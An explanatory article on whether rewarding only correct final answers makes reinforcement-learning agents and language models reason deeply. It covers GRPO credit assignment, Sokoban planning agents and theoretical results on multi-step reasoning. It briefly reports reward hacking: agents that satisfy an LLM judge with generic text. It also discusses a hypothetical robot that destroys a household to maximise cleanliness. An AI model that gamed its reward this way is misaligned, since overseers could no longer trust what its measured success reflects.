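# Does a reward for the right answer guarantee deep reasoning in a reinforcement-learning agent?

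## What is claimed, and what would count as deep reasoning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. The agent observes its environment, acts, and receives a number called the reward. A reward function calculates this number from what the agent did. Training adjusts the agent so that its reward tends to rise. The agent's way of choosing its next action is called its policy. Researchers first applied reinforcement learning to board games, video games and robot arms, and more recently to large language models that solve problems in mathematics and programming.

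A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its observation is the question plus everything it has written so far, its action is the next token, and its policy is the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens. A reasoning model writes out its working, called the chain of thought, before it answers. Developers score most such models mainly with an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result and is typically 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A process reward depends on the intermediate steps instead.

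Answers are usually much easier to check than steps, so it matters whether rewarding right answers guarantees deep reasoning. If it does, nobody needs to check the steps. Without that guarantee, a model can score very well while its working is wrong or has nothing to do with its answer.

### How a right answer changes the model

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Earlier training of language models had mostly relied on a reward model, another neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. RLVR replaces it with a verifier, a simple program that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. The program compares the final number with a known solution in mathematics and runs the code against tests in programming. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model trained with rewards only for correct answers and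 tidy formatting, with no constraint on the content of its reasoning.

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which, according to *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026), now predominates in RLVR. The model writes several answers to the same question, the verifier scores each, and the algorithm computes an "advantage" for every answer:

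advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the model writes four answers.

| Answer | Working | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68; 340 + 68 = 408 | 408 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 58; 340 + 58 = 398 | 398 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68; 340 + 68 = 418 | 418 | 0 | −1 |
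| D | 17 × 25 = 435; 435 − 17 = 408 | 408 | 1 | +1 |

The rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The algorithm applies each answer's advantage to every token in that answer. As *DRACO* (2026) explains, a positive advantage makes a token more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and a zero advantage leaves its probability unchanged.

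Both lines of answer D are false (17 × 25 is 425, and 435 − 17 is 418), but the errors cancel, so the final answer is right. A wrong step in a solution with a right final answer is called a trace error. Training reinforces D's two trace errors exactly as much as the sound arithmetic in A. It also makes the two correct products in answer C less likely because of a slip in the last addition. *TACO* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents that call software tools. The algorithm reinforces a tool call whenever the attempt succeeds, whether or not the call helped, and penalises a good call if a later one spoils the result.

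Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that the advantage cannot vary with a token's position if the only reward arrives at the end and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. They call this a failure of credit assignment, the task of working out which steps of an attempt earned or lost the reward.

"Failure" is a bit strong, because the derivation also shows that the core of GRPO is a version of REINFORCE, an older method whose updates are noisy but point, on average, towards higher expected reward. A model that writes the false line "17 × 25 = 435" will usually go on to a wrong answer, so over many groups the penalties for that line should outweigh the lucky rewards. But averaging does not correct a flawed step that leaves the chance of a right answer unchanged, because expected reward is the same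 with or without it. Examples are a false remark that the rest of the working ignores and a bogus justification for a result the model would have produced anyway.

Mishra and colleagues also suspect that uniform credit favours learning whole templates over learning to recombine steps. This remains a conjecture, because their experiment measured the structure of the training updates, not the quality of the reasoning. They used a 4-billion-parameter model on the school-level problems of the GSM8K benchmark.

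In the version of process reward that *DeepSeekMath* tried, a trained model scores each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. The correct products in C could then receive a different advantage than the incorrect addition. According to *VeriGate* (2026), outcome rewards are reliable and hard to cheat as long as the verifier is trustworthy, but they don't directly show which steps were useful. Process reward models give finer feedback, the paper says, but can be biased, miscalibrated and exploited.

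### Where the claim comes from

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the boldest general argument for relying on reward. It hypothesises that the abilities people associate with intelligence can all be explained as ways for an agent to get more reward from its environment. For example, a squirrel whose only reward is for minimising hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them, plan where to put the next ones and mislead rivals about the location. Silver and colleagues write that in an environment as complex as the natural world, any behaviour that maximises reward "must necessarily exhibit those abilities".

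"Reward Is Enough" suggests that the choice of reward matters little. An agent that earned +1 for each round pebble it collected might eventually need to understand tides, build tools and persuade people to help. The paper's best real example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi from an outcome reward: zero until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. AlphaZero developed new opening sequences and a grasp of how local battles in Go interact across the board.

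Applied to reasoning, the argument is that a model that maximises its right answers on hard problems must solve them, and solving them requires reasoning, so the model must reason. Silver and colleagues don't make this argument in detail. They work through seven abilities, from perception to general intelligence, and mention reasoning only in a list of further abilities for the reader to consider.

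They also don't claim a guarantee. They use "must necessarily" only for behaviour that already maximises reward. They separately conjecture that powerful agents in complex environments will learn to behave this way. They give no theoretical guarantee about how much experience that learning would take, and they accept that someone could construct environments in which it fails.

It is easy to confuse this hypothesis with an older one from Richard Sutton, a co-author of *Reward is enough*. Sutton's reward hypothesis, from 2004, is about expressing goals: anything people mean by a goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this holds. They treat a goal as a preference ordering over possible histories (with chances attached), and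 prove that a reward depending only on the latest experience can represent the ordering if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

- Completeness: any two prospects can be ranked, with ties allowed.
- Transitivity: the ranking has no cycles.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into both sides, in equal proportion, never reverses a preference.
- Continuity: between a better and a worse prospect there is always a gamble exactly as good as any prospect ranked between them.
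- Temporal indifference: putting the same experience in front of two histories scales the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that experience.

The axioms exclude some goals. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that completeness rules out values that cannot be compared, and that independence rules out some attitudes to risk.

A designer who wants right answers reached by valid steps can still express that goal with a rule that scores the whole text, giving 1 to answer A and 0 to answer D. The difficulty is in applying the rule reliably. An outcome reward expresses a different goal, and the question is whether pursuing that goal produces valid reasoning as a by-product.

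### What the critics said

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that intelligent agents have conflicting aims, and that a weighted sum of those aims cannot reach every optimal trade-off between them. Silver and colleagues had already said that one number can represent weighted combinations, and that a solution to the general problem of maximising reward covers the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, a list of rewards with only one entry. They still accept the hypothesis for some abilities, including knowledge, learning and imitation. This dispute looks secondary for reasoning, because right answers and valid steps seldom conflict in a maths problem. The problem with an outcome reward is that it leaves out validity entirely.

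Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, raises an objection that bears more directly on reasoning. Silver and colleagues had imagined a kitchen robot whose reward for cleanliness drives it to learn perception, memory, language and some social skill. Glukhov replies that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. Silver and colleagues could answer that in their example the reward comes from occasional human inspection, and an inspector would presumably give that a low score. But Glukhov anticipates this kind of repair, and argues that if the designer builds constraints into the reward or the kitchen, an intelligent human has supplied the intelligence that the reward was supposed to produce. Glukhov seems right that somebody has to rule out the unwanted ways of earning reward, since maximising reward yields whatever earns it in that environment.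 For a reasoning model, the unwanted way is a shortcut that reaches the right answer without the reasoning the task was meant to require.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) complains that the hypothesis is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that its proponents show only that it is consistent with known successes, without giving specific evidence for it. They could point to AlphaZero and to agents that learned Atari games and robotic grasping, but they themselves describe these examples as far narrower than the environments of natural intelligence. The complaint has force against a claim about "intelligence" in general, but a claim about one ability can escape it if the ability is defined so that an experiment could show that an agent lacks it.

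### Four properties that can be tested

Deep reasoning here means that an agent works through several steps that build on one another, the steps are valid, the answer depends on them, and they carry over to harder problems. Each of these four properties has its own kind of test.

1. There are several dependent steps. Later steps use the results of earlier ones, as 340 + 68 uses both products. An experimenter can build problems whose shortest solution has a known number of steps.
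2. The steps are valid. Each follows from the question and from what came before, which a person or a program can check line by line.
3. The answer depends on the steps. If an experimenter changes or deletes a step that matters, the answer should change with it.
4. The skill transfers. The agent still succeeds on problems that are harder than those in training, for instance because they need more steps.

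An agent can have some of these without the others. Answer D has dependent steps, and its result follows from a number computed on the way, but the steps are invalid. A model that has memorised 17 × 24 = 408 could reproduce the working in answer A and still finish with 408 after someone changed the 68 to 58. Its steps would be valid, but its answer would not depend on them. A model that multiplies two-digit numbers flawlessly but fails at four digits has learned a real skill that doesn't transfer. Measuring accuracy on new problems of the familiar size would reveal none of these defects.

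The steps don't have to be text. A game-playing agent has no chain of thought, so its steps, if it takes any, are computations inside the network, and an experimenter has to look for them there. A language model might also compute its answer internally and write something unrelated. If changing the text doesn't change the answer, that is evidence that the answer didn't depend on the written reasoning, but the model may still have reasoned internally.

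### What a guarantee would need

With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, the quantity that training tries to raise is a sum of two probabilities:

expected reward = P(right answer by deep reasoning) + P(right answer some other way)

The reward does not favour either term over the other. An outcome reward may still produce deep reasoning often, or even usually, but guaranteeing it requires three conditions.

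For the reward to guarantee reasoning, the task must be impossible to solve without it. Otherwise the second term can be large, and an agent can collect the reward by other means. Random guessing earns an average of half the available reward on balanced yes-or-no questions, and memorisation can earn all of it when the questions repeat. Silver and colleagues assume that rich environments require the abilities in question, which is plausible for a squirrel in a forest. A collection of maths problems with short numerical answers is a much poorer environment, and each collection needs to be checked to see whether it requires reasoning.

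The reward must also distinguish reasoned from unreasoned success. An outcome reward would do this automatically on a task that could be solved only by reasoning, because every success would be reasoned. Few tasks are like that. A model that hasn't memorized the product of 17 and 24 may have to compute something to find it, but the steps it writes down don't all have to be true, and answers A and D both score 1. When a task allows unreasoned success, a reward that depends only on the answer can't distinguish it from reasoned success.

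Finally, training must find the reasoning policy. An agent that never earns the reward learns nothing from it, even if the reward and the task are perfect. When every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, every reward equals the group mean, so all the advantages are zero and the question contributes nothing to learning. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. At that group size, a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will have no correct answers in about 94% of groups, and one that solves it once in a million will have none in practically all of them. Mishra and colleagues note that this can also help, because training concentrates on questions at the edge of the model's ability, where some attempts succeed and others fail. A question bank that increases gradually in difficulty might therefore improve a model a great deal. But the advantages are also zero when every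 answer in the group is right, so once a shortcut solves a question every time, training on that question no longer favors reasoning over the shortcut.

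## Does an agent rewarded only for solving a puzzle learn to plan?

An agent rewarded only for solving a puzzle sometimes learns to plan. Researchers have trained two kinds of agent on the same box-pushing puzzle with almost the same reward. A small recurrent network, which has a memory that it updates as it plays, learned to plan dozens of moves ahead. A language model that writes its thoughts before it moves mostly learned to write less.

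AlphaZero, the best real example in *Reward is enough*, can't settle the question because its designers built planning in. They gave it the rules of each game and a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of moves and compares where they lead. AlphaZero learned from the outcome reward which moves and positions were promising, but it didn't have to learn to look ahead. Its successor MuZero learns its own model of the game but also applies Monte Carlo tree search to that model, as Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. An agent with no built-in search would be a better test.

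The puzzle is Sokoban, in which the player walks around a walled grid and must push every box onto a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and an 8 × 8 playing area. A program generates hundreds of thousands of them, and researchers test agents on levels not used in training, so memorising solutions doesn't help.

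The usual Sokoban reward covers intermediate progress as well as solving the puzzle. The agent gets 10 points for finishing the level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off. It also loses points for each step, 0.01 in the original experiments and 0.1 in a later replication. The reward for placing a box encourages visible progress, even when placing it too early blocks the rest of the level. But no part of the reward depends on what the agent computes between moves, so this is still a fair test of whether rewarding results produces planning.

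### A network with no built-in planner

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced an agent called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its memory has the same layout as the board, so every square has its own set of numbers. Each round of computation updates a square's numbers using those of its neighbours. The main version has three layers of memory and runs through all of them three times before each move. The agent is "model-free", which means its designers gave it neither the rules of the game nor a component for simulating future moves.

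After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of the test levels. Other networks trained on the same task did worse:

| Network | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep, with no memory between moves) | 14% | 96% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A (built to simulate future moves) | 21% | 84% |
| Flat LSTM (memory without the board's layout) | 5% | 74% |
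| VIN (built around a planning calculation) | 12% | 56% |

The two networks in the table with planning machinery finished behind three that had none.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planner to cope with new situations, learn from limited data and make good use of extra thinking time. The DRC did all three. When trained on levels with four boxes and tested on levels with seven, its performance fell by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for a smaller version with one layer and one round of computation. With only 10,000 training levels, the gap between success on training levels and on new ones was 6.5% for the DRC and 33.5% for the smaller version. To test thinking time, the experimenters blocked the agent's moves for up to ten steps at the start of a level while its computation continued. The DRC's success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%, while a simple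 LSTM's didn't improve.

### Finding the plan and changing it

This behaviour suggests planning, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce it too. Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside a DRC agent. They define planning as forming sequences of future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and letting these sequences influence the agent's actions.

The experimenters used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each could also predict that this would never happen. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, although each used just the 32 activations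 for a single square. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. When the experimenters held the agent still for five steps, the predictions moved closer to what it later did, so the plan was improving before the first move.

A probe can also find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues edited the plans to see whether the agent's behaviour changed. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then changed the activations so that the squares on the short route read "never" and one square pointed towards the long route. The agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited. Random edits of similar size succeeded in about 30%. Edits to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random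 edits.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a tougher version of this test on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Editing the planned direction of a box changed its actual direction as intended 49% of the time on average. That rose to 82% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. Edits to the player's planned path worked only 7% of the time. The earlier study probably achieved near-perfect steering of the player partly because its levels were simple and purpose-built. The evidence that the network uses a plan is much stronger for the boxes than for the player.

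The agent apparently learned to give itself more time to think. It sometimes walked in a loop without touching a box, although it lost 0.1 points for every step. Most loops began in the first five steps of a level, when the plan was still poor, and the plan improved faster during loops than at comparable moments outside them. Letting the agent think for six steps without penalty at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained versions with a "do nothing" move that had a smaller penalty than walking, the agents used it in place of many of the loops. A six-step loop loses 0.6 points, so the agent's expected score breaks even if the loop raises the chance of the 10-point bonus by six percentage points. A smaller rise would be enough in practice, because an agent that gets stuck keeps losing points until time runs out.

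The two groups disagree about how the network plans. Bush and colleagues saw routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time, and compare this to bidirectional search, a known algorithm. Taufeeque and colleagues use "search" only for generating several plans, estimating the value of each and choosing the best. They looked for such values and didn't find any, though they have low confidence in this negative result. The accounts may be compatible, since a network could extend and repair a plan without comparing its value with those of other plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identifies where the network stores its planned moves and describes part of a learned model of how moves change positions.

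The DRC nearly meets the definition of deep reasoning. Its plans have many dependent steps and are usually sound, and its behaviour depends on them. Transfer is more limited. The DRC's output layers accept only boards of the original size, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced them with probes. The modified network solved 221 of 486 levels within the original size limits, but only 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions.

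### Language models on a smaller board

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained language models to act over several turns, writing their thoughts and then their moves at each turn. There were four environments:

- Bandit: a single choice between two named options. One always pays 0.15, while the other has a 25% chance of paying 1, which makes it better on average.
- Sokoban: one box on a 6 × 6 grid including the walls, with at most ten moves.
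- Frozen Lake: a walk across a grid with holes, where the player slips sideways two times out of three.
- WebShop: a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description.

The Sokoban reward had the same four parts as the DRC's, including the 0.1-point penalty for each step, plus a small penalty for answers in the wrong format. The model used in the first three environments had half a billion parameters.

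In Sokoban, the agent's written thoughts fell from an average of 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training updates. In Bandit, they fell from 66 to 18. In early Bandit answers, the agent discussed what the options' names might imply about their payouts. In later ones, it only stated its choice, as in "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon." *RAGEN* calls this repetition of rewarded phrases an "Echo Trap". In several environments, it preceded a collapse in performance.

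The experimenters also trained versions that wrote no thoughts at all:

| Test | With written thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, new names | 100% | 81.3% |
| Bandit, misleading names | 67.6% | 56.3% |
| Sokoban | 21.5% | 20.7% |
| Sokoban, new symbols | 18.8% | 26.2% |
| Larger Sokoban, two boxes | 2.3% | 2.7% |

Written thoughts helped in Bandit but not in Sokoban. On ordinary Sokoban, the difference was about two of the 256 test levels, which could easily be due to chance.

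One successful Sokoban attempt in *RAGEN* shows how an agent can earn a reward despite bad reasoning. On the first turn, the agent wrote that it had reached the target and needed to push it, but it hadn't reached the target, and targets can't be pushed. It then walked into a wall twice and went up, which happened to push the box next to the target. On the second turn, it wrote that it should push a box on its left. There was no box there, but its moves took it round to the correct side of the actual box. On the third turn, it pushed the box onto the target and received the reward.

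Wang and colleagues conclude that the reward failed to distinguish coherent reasoning from lucky trial and error. They argue that reasoning hardly emerges over many turns without "fine-grained, reasoning-aware reward signals". They also suspect that the tasks were simple enough for shallow strategies to work. If so, a better reward would fix little. In Bandit, for example, always choosing the better option is the best possible policy, so a trained agent has no need to deliberate.

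### Would a different reward have helped?

The same research group has tested both a change to the reward and a change to the choice of training examples.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VAGEN*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model that sees its environment as images. The basic reward was a fixed amount for completing the task, plus a reward for using the right format. On Sokoban, agents that thought freely and agents that didn't think both scored 0.57. But agents that thought freely did much better in Frozen Lake without slipping (0.68 against 0.09) and in a navigation task (0.67 against zero). So a reward for results alone can sustain useful written thinking in some environments.

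They then required the agent to describe the current state and predict the next one, which raised the Sokoban score to 0.61. Finally, they rewarded accurate descriptions and predictions, which another language model judged against the true positions, and assigned credit turn by turn. Together these two changes raised the score to 0.79. Each change also improved training success on its own, though turn-by-turn credit did so inconsistently. Some agents learned to satisfy the judge with generic text that would fit almost any state. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what it was meant to measure. Even with an accurate description of the board, an agent still has to plan its moves, so this reward checks only part of the reasoning. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) proposes teaching the same two skills by supervised fine-tuning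 on the agent's own experience, before reinforcement learning begins.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, offer a different diagnosis. They found that an agent's thoughts can stay fluent and varied while losing their connection to the problem in front of it, which they call "template collapse". Researchers often monitor training through entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are. But the entropy of the reasoning has two parts:

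H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

X is the input and Z is the reasoning. H(Z | X) measures how much the reasoning varies for the same input, and I(X; Z), the mutual information, measures how much the reasoning reveals about which input produced it. In template collapse, H(Z | X) stays high while I(X; Z) falls. To detect this, the researchers check whether the model assigns a piece of reasoning a higher probability after its true input than after the other inputs in the batch. If the reasoning is pure template, picking the true input this way is no better than guessing. Across training runs, the best version of this measure correlated with task success at +0.39, while the entropy measures had slightly negative correlations.

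*RAGEN-2* traces the collapse to problems on which all of an agent's attempts earn similar rewards. The agent learns little about the task from such problems, as with GRPO groups that are all right or all wrong. But training usually also includes pressures that keep the model close to its starting point or keep its outputs varied. These pressures are just as strong when the rewards barely differ, and they push the thoughts for every input in the same way. The proposed remedy is to train only on the problems where rewards vary most, without changing the reward. This raised Sokoban success from 12.9% to 28.9% in the main comparison and to 23.6% in another. In a more direct test, agents trained only on the quarter of problems with the most varied rewards reached 21.1%, against 11.0% for the quarter with the least varied.

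Part of the apparent defect in the reward may therefore have been a poor choice of training problems. However, mutual information measures whether thoughts depend on the input, not whether they are valid. When the experimenters kept every problem but discarded the middling attempts, mutual information fell from 0.83 to 0.20 even as success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%.

### Why did only one kind of agent learn to plan?

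The reward probably doesn't explain the difference, because the DRC and the language model in *RAGEN* had nearly the same one. So this reward doesn't guarantee planning by itself, and the other training conditions must matter a great deal.

The language models in *RAGEN* had far less practice than the DRC. They trained for at most 200 updates, each using 128 attempts of up to ten moves, or 256,000 moves in total. The DRC trained for a billion moves, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of its gain from extra thinking time emerged within the first 70 million. A language model starts with a lot of general knowledge, but *RAGEN* suggests that little of it concerns grid puzzles. More training might not have been enough, though, since the models' performance tended to collapse as training went on.

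The model was also large enough to solve most of the Sokoban levels, but reinforcement learning didn't find a policy that did. Wang and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning, training a model to imitate 1,000 solutions from a search program. That model solved 74.6% of the levels while writing only its moves, compared with 20.3% for reinforcement learning.

Luck probably played a part as well. An agent can stumble on the solution to a one-box puzzle within ten moves, as the successful attempt above shows. The DRC's training levels had four boxes and a median solution length of 30 moves, so an agent would almost never solve one by luck. The DRC could still start learning because it earned points for single boxes and its 900,000 training levels included easy ones. Guez and colleagues found that agents trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels, and they suspect that a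 larger set lets agents progress more gradually from easy levels to hard ones.

The DRC's architecture also suits Sokoban unusually well, because its memory is shaped like the board and it runs several rounds of computation before each move. This architecture isn't strictly necessary for planning, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet. But they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

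Finally, the DRC's plan is part of the computation that chooses its moves, whereas a language model can choose a move without using the thoughts it has written. The DRC kept pacing because the extra computation helped it solve levels. Written thoughts brought the language model no measurable benefit in Sokoban, so the reward did not favor keeping them. *RAGEN* measured the text and not the activations, so the model could have been planning internally while it wrote less, but it can't have been planning very well, because it left four out of five one-box puzzles unsolved.

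## When can a reward for the final answer teach step-by-step reasoning?

An outcome reward can teach step-by-step reasoning if the model already gets the right answer sometimes, and if a correct step makes a right answer noticeably more likely. Hard problems often don't meet one of these conditions. Adding easier problems that need the same skill can fix this, and researchers have proved that it does for one simple task.

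Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model gets each step right half the time, and a single mistake ruins the answer. The chance of success is 1 in 1,024, so only about 1.6% of GRPO groups of 16 attempts contain a success, and the model learns nothing from the rest.

Now suppose the question has only two possible answers, and a model that makes a mistake guesses between them. It will be right slightly more than half the time. Almost every group then contains both successes and failures, so the advantages aren't zero, but they depend almost entirely on luck. In 1,000 attempts, the first model would succeed about once on average, by getting all ten steps right. The second would succeed about 500 times, but only about one of those successes would come from ten correct steps.

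### A task that takes several steps

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, study a puzzle made of two chains of numbered points. Here is an instance with four points in each chain:

- First chain: 3 → 8 → 1 → 6
- Second chain: 5 → 2 → 7 → 4
- What the model sees: 2→7, 8→1, 5→2, 1→6, 3→8, 7→4, start at 3

The model has to find the end of the chain that contains the starting point. Here, the correct end is 6. The model writes one point at a time and stops as soon as it writes the end of either chain, 6 or 4. The reward is 1 if it stops at the correct end and 0 otherwise. Writing "8, 1, 6" earns the full reward, but so does writing "6" immediately or taking a roundabout path such as "2, 7, 1, 6".

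A transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) can't reliably give the answer in one step when the chain is long. It has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes the whole input at once, so it can do only a fixed number of operations in sequence before writing its first token. The chain can require more operations than that, because it can be any length.

The proof uses two classes of problems from complexity theory. TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth and moderate size whose gates can check whether enough of their inputs are on. Transformers of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single step. NC¹ allows the depth to grow slowly with the length of the input. One of the hardest problems in NC¹ is to read a long list of instructions for rearranging five objects and work out the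 final order. Ran-Milo and colleagues show how to turn this problem into a chain puzzle. If a fixed-depth transformer could solve every chain puzzle in one step, it could solve the rearranging problem too, and TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. The result therefore depends on the widely believed conjecture that they are different.

According to the theorem, a transformer of any given depth fails at some chain length if it answers without intermediate steps. A deep model might still solve short chains that way, but with long enough chains the puzzle meets the first condition for a guarantee, because full reward requires intermediate steps.

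But the reward doesn't determine what those steps are. Ran-Milo and colleagues construct one single-layer transformer that walks directly to the end of the chain, and another that usually steps backwards and occasionally forwards. The second can be designed to take arbitrarily long, but it almost never crosses to the other chain, so it almost always reaches the correct end eventually. Both earn almost the full reward, so if training produces the direct walk, that must be due to how training proceeds.

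### Why easy examples help

A simplified calculation shows how the starting point affects learning. Suppose that the model steps forward with probability q and otherwise jumps to a random point. After a random jump, it is about equally likely to finish at either end. From a distance of d steps, its chance of being right is therefore

P(right) = qᵈ + (1 − qᵈ)/2 = 1/2 + qᵈ/2

The reward for improving q from 0.5 to 0.6 depends greatly on d:

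| Steps to the end | P(right) at q = 0.5 | P(right) at q = 0.6 | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 80% | 5 |
| 5 | 51.6% | 53.9% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 50.05% | 50.30% | 0.25 |
| 20 | 50.00005% | 50.0018% | 0.0018 |

Becoming more likely to step forward clearly raises the model's expected reward when it is one step from the end, but has almost no effect when it is twenty steps away, because the model will probably get lost later anyway. The full proof also treats walks with a long jump, which end on either side equally often, separately from walks without one.

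Ran-Milo and colleagues prove two theorems about training on chains of length n. In the first, a share c of the training puzzles start within some fixed distance of the end. Training then needs time of at most order

n² / (cε²)

to reach a model whose every step is a forward step with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds for any starting point, including ones further from the end than any in training. In the second theorem, every training puzzle needs more than a fixed fraction of n steps. The model's behaviour then stays within ε of where it began for a time of at least

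ε² · exp(κn)

where κ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on n. Doubling the length of the chain multiplies the first bound by four, but it squares the exponential factor in the second.

The theorems make strong assumptions:

- The transformer has one layer and a simplified, linear form of attention, the mechanism that decides which parts of the input to use.
- Training changes only the attention weights, which initially treat all points alike. The other weights stay fixed at values that identify the two ends of each link.
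- The model writes only points, never links, and never writes the same point twice in a row.
- It starts out somewhat more likely to step forwards than backwards, and has a real chance of switching chains. How much a starting model's habits contribute in practice is a separate question.
- Training follows the exact average effect of the reward, without the noise that comes from sampling a few attempts.

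The last assumption makes the negative result more striking, since learning stalls even without randomness in the updates. The symmetry between points helps the positive result, because what the model learns about stepping forward near the end applies everywhere else. The first theorem also requires the remaining puzzles to be hard, with none of intermediate difficulty, but Ran-Milo and colleagues think this is only an artefact of the proof.

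### From the theorem to language models

Most of these assumptions turn out not to matter much. When Ran-Milo and colleagues trained all the weights of a single-layer transformer from small random values, using sampled attempts and starting points at every distance, it still learned to walk directly to the end:

| Chain length | Right answers | Solved by a direct walk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
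| 8 | 100% | 99.3% |
| 12 | 99.3% | 94.2% |

They also trained a model on chains of 12, using only starting points within four steps of the end. It solved every test puzzle by a direct walk, including those that needed 11 steps, and did better than the model trained on starting points at all distances.

For a more realistic test, they used GRPO to train two ordinary language models with 3 billion parameters each. The problems were shuffled lists of equations such as "x₆ = x₁ + x₁₅ − 1", with all arithmetic modulo 2, so every variable is 0 or 1. Each variable depends on up to two others, and the difficulty is the number of links in the longest path from a known value to the target. The reward covered only the answer and its format. All the test problems had 14 links:

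| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 14 links only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 links | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 links | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Training on hard problems alone taught the models next to nothing. They still earned plenty of reward, because the answer has only two possible values and a guess is right about half the time. But the reward probably had little to do with the steps, since a second mistake can cancel the first and make the answer right.

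Easy problems also add variety, which might have been what helped. To check this, Ran-Milo and colleagues compared two training sets with three difficulty levels each. Qwen reached 96.8% after training on levels 5, 10 and 15, and 52.9% after training on levels 13, 14 and 15.

Practising only on easy problems isn't enough either. In an earlier version of the experiment, with ordinary integers and simple chains, a model that practised on problems of one to four steps solved only 1.2% of the 14-step problems, while one that practised on problems of up to nine steps solved 80.6%. Some of the first model's failures were due to formatting, since only 7.3% of its answers were in the required format.

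The trained model's working also looked like reasoning. On problems with a single chain, another language model judged that 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the chain back from the target and then calculated forwards. The judge was told to ignore whether the working was correct, so this is evidence of the model's strategy but not of whether each step was valid.

### When the reward favours the wrong step

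Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, give a more general condition. They imagine a model that already has a set of skills and only has to learn which one to use at each step. For each skill at each step, they define a "task-advantage ratio":

ρ = P(right answer if the model uses this skill here) / P(right answer if it uses another)

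They prove that training on correct answers makes the skill more likely, on average, if ρ is above 1 and less likely if ρ is below 1. Suppose the correct skill always has a ratio of at least 1 + α, and every wrong skill has a ratio below 1. Then the number of updates needed grows with the square of the number of steps and with 1 + 1/α, so learning is slow when α is small.

The advantage, α, can be tiny. In one of the paper's examples, the model must multiply a hidden selection from d numbers, each +1 or −1. Any wrong selection gives the right answer half the time, and α is only 1/2ᵈ⁻¹, or about one in 500,000 with 20 numbers.

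Barzilai and colleagues doubt that ordinary reasoning problems are this bad, because a wrong step usually does lower the chance of a right answer. They assume the model recovers from each wrong step with probability λ, which makes α at least (1 − λ)/λ. If the model recovers half the time, α is at least 1. If it recovers nine times in ten, this lower bound falls to 0.11, and the largest possible value of the factor 1 + 1/α rises from 2 to 10. The better a model is at recovering from its mistakes, the more slowly an outcome reward teaches it to avoid them.

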